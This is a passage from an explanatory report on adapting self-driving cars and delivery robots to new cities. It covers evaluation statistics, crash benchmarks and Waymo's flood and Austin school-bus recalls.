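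Li and colleagues combined LLaDA with GPT-Driver, a planner based on a language model, which they fine-tuned on recordings from Singapore and tested on recordings from Boston. With LLaDA's advice, the average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%, but differences that small could easily be chance. The test was also a poor measure of adaptation to local rules, because most moments in a recording don't depend on them, and a car can stay within a metre of the human's path while breaking the law. Counting violations at junctions where the two cities' rules differ would have been more informative.

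The other evidence is mixed. In a survey, 24 people judged LLaDA's instructions in eight situations. They said the instruction strictly followed local law in about 70% of their answers, and that it was very or extremely helpful in 83%. In a safety check, LLaDA made no dangerous suggestions in 50 examples each of stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and crossing pedestrians. These situations call for much the same response everywhere, so the check doesn't show whether LLaDA handles local differences correctly. One of the paper's examples suggests that it sometimes doesn't. When an emergency vehicle approaches a queue on a German motorway, drivers in the left lane have to move left and everyone else right, to open a corridor between them. LLaDA advised moving right, which is the American rule and would be wrong for a car in the left lane.

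LLaDA can help with written rules because it can look them up. No handbook gives the gap that Boston's drivers leave at 10 metres per second, or how long shoppers in an old town wait before they step off the kerb. The search finds nothing useful about such habits, leaving only what GPT-4 learned from general text. The handbook can even mislead a robot: if pedestrians have priority by law but drivers rarely stop for them, a car that expects other drivers to stop will make bad forecasts. Engineers still have to learn these habits by watching people.

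Li and colleagues acknowledge that LLaDA was too slow to run while driving and relied on scene descriptions that weren't always accurate. Current models would probably do better on both counts. A more basic weakness is that LLaDA only gives advice. GPT-Driver produces a new path after receiving it, but nothing in the system makes that path comply. If a delivery robot must never enter the tram lane, it is safer to have a separate check reject any path that enters it, however confident the policy is. Engineers could use a language model to draft such rules from the town's by-laws and have a person approve them before the robot arrives.

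### Restricting where and when the robot may drive

When a robot handles a situation badly and engineers can't fix that quickly, they can keep it out of that situation. Waymo did this with floods. In May 2025, one of its cars drove into flood water in Austin, and the passenger had to find a way out. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to get through, slowed down, and kept going.

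The detector had therefore worked, and the fault was in how the car responded. The car needed to treat possibly impassable water as a reason to stop. A better flood detector or a wider error bound around the water's position wouldn't have been enough.

Waymo restricted its operating scope the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. No vehicle had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and had already applied the restrictions.

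These restrictions were only an interim remedy. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May from the US road safety regulator, lists the final remedy as still under development and requires Waymo to file an amended report describing it. Three weeks after the incident, the cars were avoiding likely floods, but Waymo had not yet given the regulator a permanent fix for how they behaved when they reached one.

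Such restrictions depend on accurate forecasts and maps. They may work well for a low-lying road in a storm, but they can't account for a burst water main on a dry day. They also reduce the number of orders the company fills. Suppose a delivery robot gets 1,000 orders, 50 of them in heavy rain, and completes 99% in dry weather and 80% in rain. If it accepts them all, it completes about 980, or 98%. If it stops working in the rain, its success rate rises to 99%, but it completes only about 940. The restriction prevents ten failures but also loses 40 successful deliveries, which is worthwhile if a failure means losing the robot in a river but not if it means cold food. A company that publishes its success rate should therefore also publish the share of orders it turned away.

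### Whether every city needs its own preparation

Waymo and Tesla disagree publicly about how much of this work a new city requires. Waymo maps the city in detail, tests in simulators and on a closed course, then drives the city's streets with a person in the front seat and employees as passengers before it opens the service to the public. In Phoenix, test rides with a driver began more than three years before the paid driverless service opened to everyone in 2020. Waymo says preparation now takes less time because it can apply what it learned elsewhere. Its product manager Aman Nalavade told Reuters that the company needs to understand what is particular to each city and that getting this wrong carries a lot of risk.

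Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that this is too slow and expensive. Tesla's cars rely on cameras and a network that turns video directly into driving decisions, and Musk has said they don't need high-precision local maps. He argues that once the system works in a few American cities, it will work in all of them, so each additional city will cost little. He has also called Waymo's local solutions "quite fragile". A car that depends on a map could have trouble when the road no longer matches it, or be unable to leave the mapped area.

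Waymo's high costs and slow expansion gave this argument some support. Bank of America's analysts estimated that Waymo lost $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2024, and by August 2025 it served areas with about 3% of the US population. Paul Miller, an analyst at Forrester, considered Waymo's approach safer and more realistic in the short term, and Tesla's riskier but far cheaper to expand worldwide. Wayve's and Nuro's supervised drives in unfamiliar cities also make it plausible that a broadly trained policy can drive without a local map.

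In May 2026, however, Reuters reported that Tesla had done a lot of local preparation itself. Reuters interviewed nine former data labellers, who annotate driving videos for training, and a former self-driving engineer. Before launching its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, Tesla spent months filming a limited zone, including its traffic lights and signs. Labellers annotated the videos so that the software could handle hazards such as emergency vehicles. Their department in Utah doubled to about 300 people in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on Austin. One former labeller said the company kept the area small so that it could train the cars on particular manoeuvres on particular streets. Four former employees said Tesla couldn't do this kind of work on a large scale.

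Reuters doesn't name the former employees, who may have grievances, but several gave similar accounts and Tesla didn't respond to detailed questions. If they are right, Tesla's early service in Austin is not evidence that its cars can operate without local preparation. Their accounts don't establish that the cars depend on a stored map as Waymo's do, however. Much of what the labellers describe is further training on local data, which changes the policy's weights, whereas Waymo's map is an input to the policy.

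It does undermine the claim about cost. If the department grew steadily from 150 to 300 people over six months and everyone worked on Austin, that would be about 110 person-years of labelling. Some of them did other work, so the true figure is lower, but nearly a year after the launch Tesla had only about 50 robotaxis in the city. Musk had predicted in July 2025 that the service would reach half the US population by the end of that year. Waymo was operating in 11 metropolitan areas by May 2026. Tesla started in Dallas and Houston in April 2026. If those cities needed much less work than Austin, its argument about scale could still prove right.

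Waymo's preparation has its own gaps. The company met local officials for more than a year before its Austin launch, yet police there said that its cars often ignored officers' hand signals. Mapping the streets doesn't prepare a car to interpret those signals. One car also drove into a flood two months after the service opened.

A map error causes trouble in the place the map describes, while retraining a shared policy can change how cars drive everywhere. Waymo changed its maps and restricted its cars within a day of the April flood. Former Tesla staff said that each update to the policy improved some behaviours and made others worse, and that the distance between human interventions went up and down without consistent improvement.

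## Measuring whether local tuning worked

After engineers adjust a robot to a new place, they need to know whether it does better there, whether it is safe enough to work there, and whether it has become worse anywhere else. They can detect an improvement in the success rate from a few hundred deliveries. Showing that serious accidents are rare takes millions of miles, and a check for harm elsewhere has to cover every site where the robot already works.

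### Comparing the policy before and after

Suppose the delivery robot completes 40 of 50 test deliveries in the old town before local calibration and 45 of 50 afterwards. That is a gain of 10 percentage points, but luck affects both results. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.071

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, from about −4 to +24 points. The robot may have improved a lot or become slightly worse. If the true success rates were 80% and 90%, the engineers would need about 200 deliveries with each version for an 80% chance of a clear result. For a true gain from 80% to 85%, they would need about 900.

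This arithmetic assumes that the deliveries are independent, but ten deliveries on the same wet market day share the weather and the crowd. Suppose the engineers test each version on a separate set of five days, with ten deliveries a day, and outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.2. The 50 deliveries for each version then give about as much information as 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −13 and +33 points.

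Paired trials remove much of this noise. The engineers send both versions along the same routes on the same days, in random order, and look at the deliveries that only one version completed. The routes should be absent from the local training data. If the adjusted policy completed the same 40 deliveries as before plus five more, the interval narrows to about +2 to +18. Even that interval is too narrow for so few differences, since five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. If the adjusted policy gained eight deliveries and lost three, the interval is −3 to +23, hardly narrower than without pairing. Pairing helps most when both versions fail under the same conditions.

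### Stopping a test early

Stopping a test after 30 deliveries instead of 200 saves time when the answer is already clear. But engineers who check for a significant result after every delivery, and stop when they get one, are more likely to mistake luck for a real difference. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) showed in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that a standard test exceeds its stated false-alarm rate when applied repeatedly in this way.

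Their alternative, STEP, allows a check after every trial. The engineers first choose the maximum number of trials per policy and the false-alarm rate they will accept, which is the chance of declaring a winner between two equally good policies. For each number of trials, a computer works out which scores are lopsided enough to justify stopping. It includes as many scores as it can without exceeding the false-alarm rate permitted by that point. The permitted rate grows evenly, so with a limit of 5% and up to 500 trials, it rises by 0.01 percentage points per trial. After each trial, the engineers look up the current score and either declare one policy better or continue.

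Snyder and colleagues tried STEP on results from robot arms, with a 5% limit. The ranges in the table come from using different maximum numbers of trials.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less and more training | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects more and less often | 59% and 68% | None after 100 |
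| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | None after 100 |

The spill comparison tested one policy under two sets of conditions, so the same method can measure how much worse a policy performs in a new place. For the carrot comparisons, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a reliable decision would require allowing about 500 trials per policy. The delivery robot's 10-point gain is much closer to the gaps in those comparisons than to the gap in the towel comparison, so early stopping might not save its engineers many trials. STEP also keeps only a running total for each policy, which discards the extra information in paired trials.

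### What a clean record rules out

A higher success rate doesn't show that the robot is safe, because serious accidents are too rare to appear in a few hundred deliveries. The engineers may have a record with no accidents at all and need to know what it rules out. If accidents happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when

λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so λ ≈ 3/n

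If robots travel n miles without an event, we can rule out event rates above 3/n per mile with 95% confidence (the rule of three). After 100,000 local miles without an event, we can therefore rule out only rates above 30 per million miles. Twenty robots each covering 20 miles a day would take 250 days to travel that far.

Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets it serves are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death. A new driverless car would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to rule out a higher injury crash rate than human drivers have, and about 14 million miles without a serious injury or death to do the same for those crashes. This is why Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, say that demonstrating very low accident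 rates by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles.

The 95% means that a robot with a rate above 30 per million would have less than a 5% chance of completing 100,000 miles without an event. It doesn't mean that a robot that does so has a 95% chance of having a rate below 30 per million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the second claim requires Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible rate before the test (the prior) and updates it with the results.

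### Borrowing evidence from other places

A developer that has already driven millions of miles elsewhere will want to count some of them. A simple method gives each outside mile and event a weight w between 0 and 1:

rate = (local events + w × outside events) / (local miles + w × outside miles)

Suppose the robots have had 20 events in 10 million miles elsewhere and one event in their first 100,000 local miles.

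| Weight on outside evidence | Estimated local rate per million miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 6.0 |
| None | 10.0 |

The estimate varies almost fivefold depending on a number the engineers have to choose. The local data can't show which value is right, because one event is weak evidence that the town is more dangerous. Even if the rate there were the same as elsewhere, there would be an 18% chance of at least one event in 100,000 miles.

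Insurers face the same problem when they set a price for a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied a standard insurance method to 648 reported Waymo crashes in four cities. It gives a city's own record the weight

Z = miles / (miles + K)

and gives the average of all the cities the remaining weight. K is large when crash counts are noisy and small when cities truly differ. Phoenix's own record got a weight of 0.46 and Austin's got 0.12. Austin's observed rate of 10.2 crashes per million miles therefore came down to 6.1, close to the overall 5.6.

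These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, so the record of a city with 100,000 miles would get a weight of only 0.2%. But four cities are too few to establish how much cities differ, and the mileage is also uncertain. Jang divided recent miles among cities by their share of Waymo's total since launch, which gave Austin 6.3%. Austin was added late, and Waymo's later figures imply that it supplied about 11% of the four cities' miles in the first half of 2026, so its true crash rate was probably lower than 10.2.

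Jang's results show that outside evidence shouldn't get full weight. When Jang left out each city in turn, a single pooled rate predicted the missing city's crashes far worse than models that let cities differ. Giving more weight to cities with similar streets and populations didn't clearly improve the predictions, but Jang estimates that detecting such an improvement reliably would take about twelve cities.

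The forecasts for cities with no local record are very uncertain, with a 95% interval for Boston of 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles. The central forecasts for Boston, Miami and Denver are between 0.7 and 1.2, well below the observed rates in all four existing cities. This is probably because they leave out the effect of Waymo's most widely used software version, which the model associates with more crashes. An insurer would be unwise to use these forecasts as they stand.

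### Justifying the discount

Another approach starts from what an assessor is prepared to defend. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Adverse conditions make up 14% of driving scenarios in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. The assessor makes three judgments before looking at the car's record:

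- They are 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in winter.
- They are 80% confident of the same in summer.
- They are 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

Many priors fit these judgments. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable of them, so the assessor doesn't have to defend any particular one. In the example, the claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this minimum to about 89.9%.

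Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario counts for about 12% of a summer one on average. Each additional winter scenario adds less, though, and the assessor's initial judgments limit how much winter driving can contribute. A company therefore can't make up for a lack of local testing just by driving more miles elsewhere.

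The judgment that the new conditions are no worse is the hardest to defend. It is plausible when winter turns to summer, but not when a robot leaves a quiet campus for a crowded old town. The method also assumes that the car hasn't changed, and its authors leave software updates to future work. It therefore doesn't cover a policy that engineers have fine-tuned for the town. It is better suited to a robot that they have restricted to easier streets without changing its policy.

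### Combining simulated and real runs

Simulated deliveries offer a different kind of extra evidence, but their success rate may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct it with a method called prediction-powered inference. They run some of the same situations in simulation and in reality, then calculate

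estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The first average covers many simulated runs. The second covers only the paired runs and measures how far off the simulator is.

Suppose the delivery robot succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated deliveries. The engineers choose 60 situations at random and reproduce them in the town. The real robot succeeds in 48 of them (80%) and the simulated one in 54 (90%), so the simulator overstates the success rate by 10 points. Subtracting those 10 points from 92% gives an estimated real success rate of 82%.

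The gain in precision depends on how often the paired results agree. With the 60 real deliveries alone, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. If the simulator wrongly predicted success for six of them and was right about the rest, the margin falls to about 8 points. If it was wrong about twelve, with nine false successes and three false failures, the margin is 11 points and the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator. Its average error is the same in both cases, so a simulator with the right overall success rate can still be useless if it mispredicts too many individual deliveries.

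Badithela and colleagues tested their version of the method, SureSim, on robot arms. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the interval was about 14% narrower than with the real results alone. SureSim therefore needed over 25% fewer hardware trials to get an interval of the same width. For a fine-tuned version of π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in trials was over 20%.

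Removing the hardest starting position from the π0 test dropped the correlation to −0.05, and the simulator no longer helped. It had correctly predicted that this position was harder than the others, but not which attempts from the easier positions would fail. The same could happen as a delivery robot improves and its remaining failures come from small details that the simulator leaves out.

Prediction-powered inference is also of little use for measuring the rate of very rare accidents. If a robot has one serious collision in a million miles, 60 paired deliveries will almost certainly contain none, so they can't show whether the simulator's collision rate is right. Other research offers limited help. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of studies comparing simulated and real driving, found 107 that compared sensor data or perception and 96 that compared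 driving behaviour, but only 34 that compared safety outcomes such as collisions.

### Matching the human benchmark to the place

An estimate of the local accident rate needs a baseline. For cars, the usual one is human driving, which varies widely between places. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), drivers on ordinary streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A national average would be about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. Across 50 urban areas, the rate was 2.3 times as high on ordinary streets as on freeways.

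Risk also depends on the hour. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates are roughly two to six times the average, but only 1.5% of human driving takes place then. Robotaxis do much more of their driving at night. A fair benchmark therefore weights human crash rates by where and when the robot drives:

benchmark = Σ (share of the robot's miles in k) × (human crash rate in k)

where k is, for example, one district at one time of day. Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles by day and 4 at night, and do 5% of their driving at night. Their overall rate is 1.15. For a robot that does 25% of its driving at night, the benchmark is 1.75. A robot with 1.4 crashes per million miles would look worse than people against the first figure and better against the second.

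Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues made this adjustment for Waymo's cars in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as the cars would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the general crash rate, depending on the type of crash. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 82% below the adjusted benchmark. Without the adjustment, Waymo's rate would still have been below the benchmark, but only by somewhere between 69% and 75%.

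Tired and drunk drivers cause part of the extra risk at night. A matched benchmark compares the robot with the people who drive at that hour, which is a lower standard than a sober, rested driver. A delivery robot on the pavement has no obvious human counterpart, so its operator would have to justify an acceptable accident rate some other way.

### The insurers' comparison of July 2026

Waymo's researchers produced these comparisons, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, published one in July. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that companies must send to the US road safety regulator.

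The main difficulty was that companies had to report incidents that a human driver would ignore, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. People leave about half of crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Including doubtful cases, they kept 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. They compared these with police records for the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

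| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall result is strong evidence that the cars crashed less often than human drivers in these areas. The mix of cities hardly affects it, since weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%. The reports required some judgment, but the researchers counted the doubtful cases against Waymo.

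The Austin result is weak evidence on its own. With only two crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the cars could have been 87% safer than people or almost four times as dangerous. Anyone who relied on the 68% figure for Austin would have been giving evidence from the other three cities nearly full weight. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo launches in future.

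By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, 38 times as many as in the IIHS study. The company reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers. Waymo did this analysis itself, and it covers a narrower category of crash, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues' IIHS benchmark for the urban area is 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo weights its figure towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers on both comparisons, by 76% in the IIHS data and 90% in Waymo's. But a car with three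 injury crashes per million miles would be far more dangerous than human drivers by the IIHS benchmark and safer by Waymo's. A developer should therefore choose its benchmark before it sees the results.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. This lowers the number of injuries without any improvement in driving, so the rate for all crashes is a better measure of how well the cars drive.

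### Testing every earlier site again

A policy can pass all these local checks and still have become worse somewhere else. Engineers look for this with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change. How much they have to repeat depends on what they changed. A LoRA adapter that the robot loads only in the old town can't affect its behaviour on the campus. If the engineers changed the shared weights, they need to retest every site. Even with an adapter, they should check how the robot handles snow, ambulances and other situations that the old town's recordings may lack.

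A good test set for each site includes a random sample of ordinary situations and every situation where the robot has failed before. Engineers run the old and new policies on each set and compare them site by site, because an average would hide a large drop in performance at a small site. Some situations should stay hidden from the people who tune the policy. Otherwise, they may keep adjusting it until it passes the known tests without making it better at the site.

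Engineers need to set a margin, such as two percentage points, and show that the new policy isn't worse than the old one by more than that. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a very small test would almost never find one. If both versions succeed 95% of the time, each needs about 2,000 runs per site for a 90% chance of passing. In a simulator, engineers can replay the same situations with both versions. If the outcomes differ in only 2% of pairs, about 430 pairs are enough.

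The more sites there are, the more likely a harmless update is to fail at one of them by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing at each of 20 sites, and the results are independent, it has only a 12% chance of passing at all of them. To restore a 90% chance overall, the engineers need to raise the chance at each site to 99.5%, which takes about twice as many runs. They could instead test less and accept a few failures as bad luck, but the update might have made the robot worse at one of those sites.

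Snyder and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tested whether one policy was better than another at each of three simulated tasks. The gaps in success rate were 30, 16 and 3 percentage points. STEP reached a decision on all three tasks after a total of 392 trials per policy, instead of the planned 1,500, and more than half of the 392 were on the task with the smallest gap. They limited the false-alarm rate to 1% per task to keep the total at 3%. A limit of 3% per task would have been enough, because the claim that the policy is better at all three tasks can be wrong only if the test gives a false alarm on a task where it isn't better.

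Public crash records can't yet replace such tests. Jang's model includes a term for software versions that do unusually well or badly in one city, which is what a regression test is meant to detect. The estimated size of this effect was 0.28 on a logarithmic scale, or a typical difference of about a third. But the prior already had an average of 0.24, so the crash data barely changed the estimate. An update could make Waymo's cars better in Phoenix and worse in San Francisco without these records showing it.

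### Results by group and type of street

An average can also hide a decline within one town. For example, the robot may get better with most adults but worse with wheelchair users. Engineers should therefore report results separately for different kinds of street and for groups such as children, older people and people with mobility aids.

Dividing the data leaves much less evidence about each part. If engineers split 100,000 accident-free miles equally among five groups and four types of street, each of the 20 combinations has 5,000 miles. By the rule of three, that is enough to exclude only accident rates above 600 per million miles. If they test each combination for a decline at the 5% level, there is also a 64% chance that at least one will appear worse even if nothing has changed.

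The IIHS study had too little data to show whether Waymo's cars were worse than people around cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this came from three crashes, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's reports were also more likely than police records to include very minor contact with cyclists. The early figure was still a reason to keep watching. In Waymo's data to June 2026, its cars had 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 predicted by the human benchmark.

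Comparisons by street type require mileage by street type, which companies seldom publish. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate crash rates by street type, so the difference may only mean that Waymo's cars did more of their driving on slow roads.

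*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the lack of mileage by comparing each crash type's share of the total for driverless cars and for human drivers. This can show where the remaining crashes are concentrated, but a larger share doesn't mean a higher rate. In Waymo's figures, rear-end collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and nearly half of those involving Waymo's cars. Waymo's cars have 48% fewer of these collisions per mile, but the share is larger because other types of crash fell even more.

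In a delivery robot's first months in a town, engineers can compare groups better by counting more frequent events, such as emergency stops, missed detections and times a person has to step into the road to get past. They should decide in advance which few comparisons matter most, such as children outside the school, and arrange extra trials for those, because random sampling alone might produce only a handful of encounters with wheelchair users in a month. They then have to weight the results of the extra trials by how common each situation is before including them in the town's overall score.

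## Release, monitoring and repair, with the Austin school bus case

Tests before release can't cover everything a robot will meet in a new town, so developers deploy it there in stages and monitor it. Things can still go wrong after release. From autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and they kept doing so after the company announced a fix.

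### Releasing a robot in steps

A developer usually starts with supervised operation, with someone in the car or beside the robot who can take over. The service next carries only staff, then opens to the public in a small area, and later expands its area or hours. At each step the robot encounters more situations and has less help nearby. The engineers should decide in advance which events would make them pause or return to an earlier step, because a bad week is easier to explain away once customers rely on the service.

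A fleet that has passed all these stages still gets regular software updates, which need the same caution. Installing a release on a few vehicles first catches common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week, and a new release makes its cars illegally pass one in 500 of them. If 5% of the cars run the release for two weeks, they meet 300 buses and have a 55% chance of passing none illegally. Once the whole fleet has the release, its cars illegally pass about six buses a week.

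### Who has to approve a release

In the United States, no federal agency approves a self-driving system before it goes on the road. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) that manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. In countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, an authority generally approves each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it.

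California adds its own requirements through two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the vehicle and the territory, while the Public Utilities Commission reviews the company's passenger safety plan. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) shows that the company still had to submit an updated plan to the commission after the DMV had approved a new vehicle, the Ojai, and a larger territory. The DMV can also narrow a company's operating scope later. According to *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), from the Albanian news site Albeu, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after cars had entered sections closed for roadworks.

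These approvals concern a vehicle, a territory and a plan for passengers. The problem Waymo acknowledged in Austin began with a software update to cars already in service.

### Why cars that had stopped drove on

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in.

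Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation of why its cars didn't always wait for school buses. The cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and it installed this software widely in mid-September. The new predictions sometimes led the software to class a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the way.

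According to Waymo, the older feature had not caused this problem before the August release. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average. A test that compared them only with what other road users did next could have shown an improvement while the cars became more dangerous around buses. To find the fault, engineers would have needed a closed-loop test that included a stopped bus and lasted long enough for the car to start moving again.

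The first event that Waymo traces to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident on the same date, which may be the same event. In Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove across the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

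NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on a media report about that single incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

### The November fix and the recall

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in how often cars passed buses with the arm out. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed software that no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying still for a school bus. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after they all had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

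Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout. If the August release was the cause, Waymo could perhaps have gone back to the previous one in the meantime, though it would have lost any other improvements in the new version.

The Austin school district had counted more violations than the 12 Waymo linked to the fault. By 1 December it had issued the company's 20th citation of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), so at least eight were not among Waymo's 12. Some of these may have happened before most cars had the August release, and Waymo may not yet have traced others, but a second cause seems likely. Since May, three months before the release, Atlanta's schools had been reporting that Waymo cars were passing their buses.

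In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman objects that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, whereas the recall describes cars that had stopped or were stopping and then moved off. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that some cars treated the bus like an ordinary stop sign and others didn't stop before they reached it.

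The district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo told it on 5 November that updates were in place. But the rollout took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software, in which case their violations don't show that the fix failed. The December violations happened after the rollout finished, so old software doesn't explain them. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a recording from 19 December in which an adult and a child cross in front of a Waymo car that slows but doesn't fully stop. Children were visible in seven of the 22 recordings known by then.

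### Seven buses in a car park

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered to let Waymo use the district's buses and car park. Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. For four hours, his staff did whatever Waymo asked. Waymo later said that it and the district had collected data together on "various light patterns and conditions". Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations afterwards.

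The session could help with recognition. Manufacturers may place the lights differently, and a lamp can look bright from straight ahead but faint from the side. In a car park, engineers can record each bus from many distances and angles, with its lights on and off and its arm in and out. They then know the true state of the lights and arm in every image. These recordings could improve the detector or reveal a type of bus it handles badly.

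Sessions in a quiet car park couldn't teach the car much about traffic. According to Waymo's recall report, the main fault was the software's decision to drive on after the car had already responded to the bus. To reproduce that, the engineers would have needed a scene in which the software wrongly classed the car as being in the way. The car park also lacked drivers who overtake the waiting car, children who run back for a forgotten bag, and a bus that comes into view at 35 mph across several lanes.

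The recordings also show only seven buses in one place on one day, so they might not include the detector's main problem if that was low sun behind the lights or rain on the lens. The session may still have been useful despite the later violations, because Waymo was still reviewing the data when it responded to the new videos. Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests that by December it was looking beyond the fault it had described in the recall.

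### The remote assistant's "No"

The next month, a car passed a school bus after requesting help from a person. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes each way and no central divider. The bus's lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

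The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service through which people elsewhere advise driverless cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver then passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed and was the sixth to pass. There was no crash.

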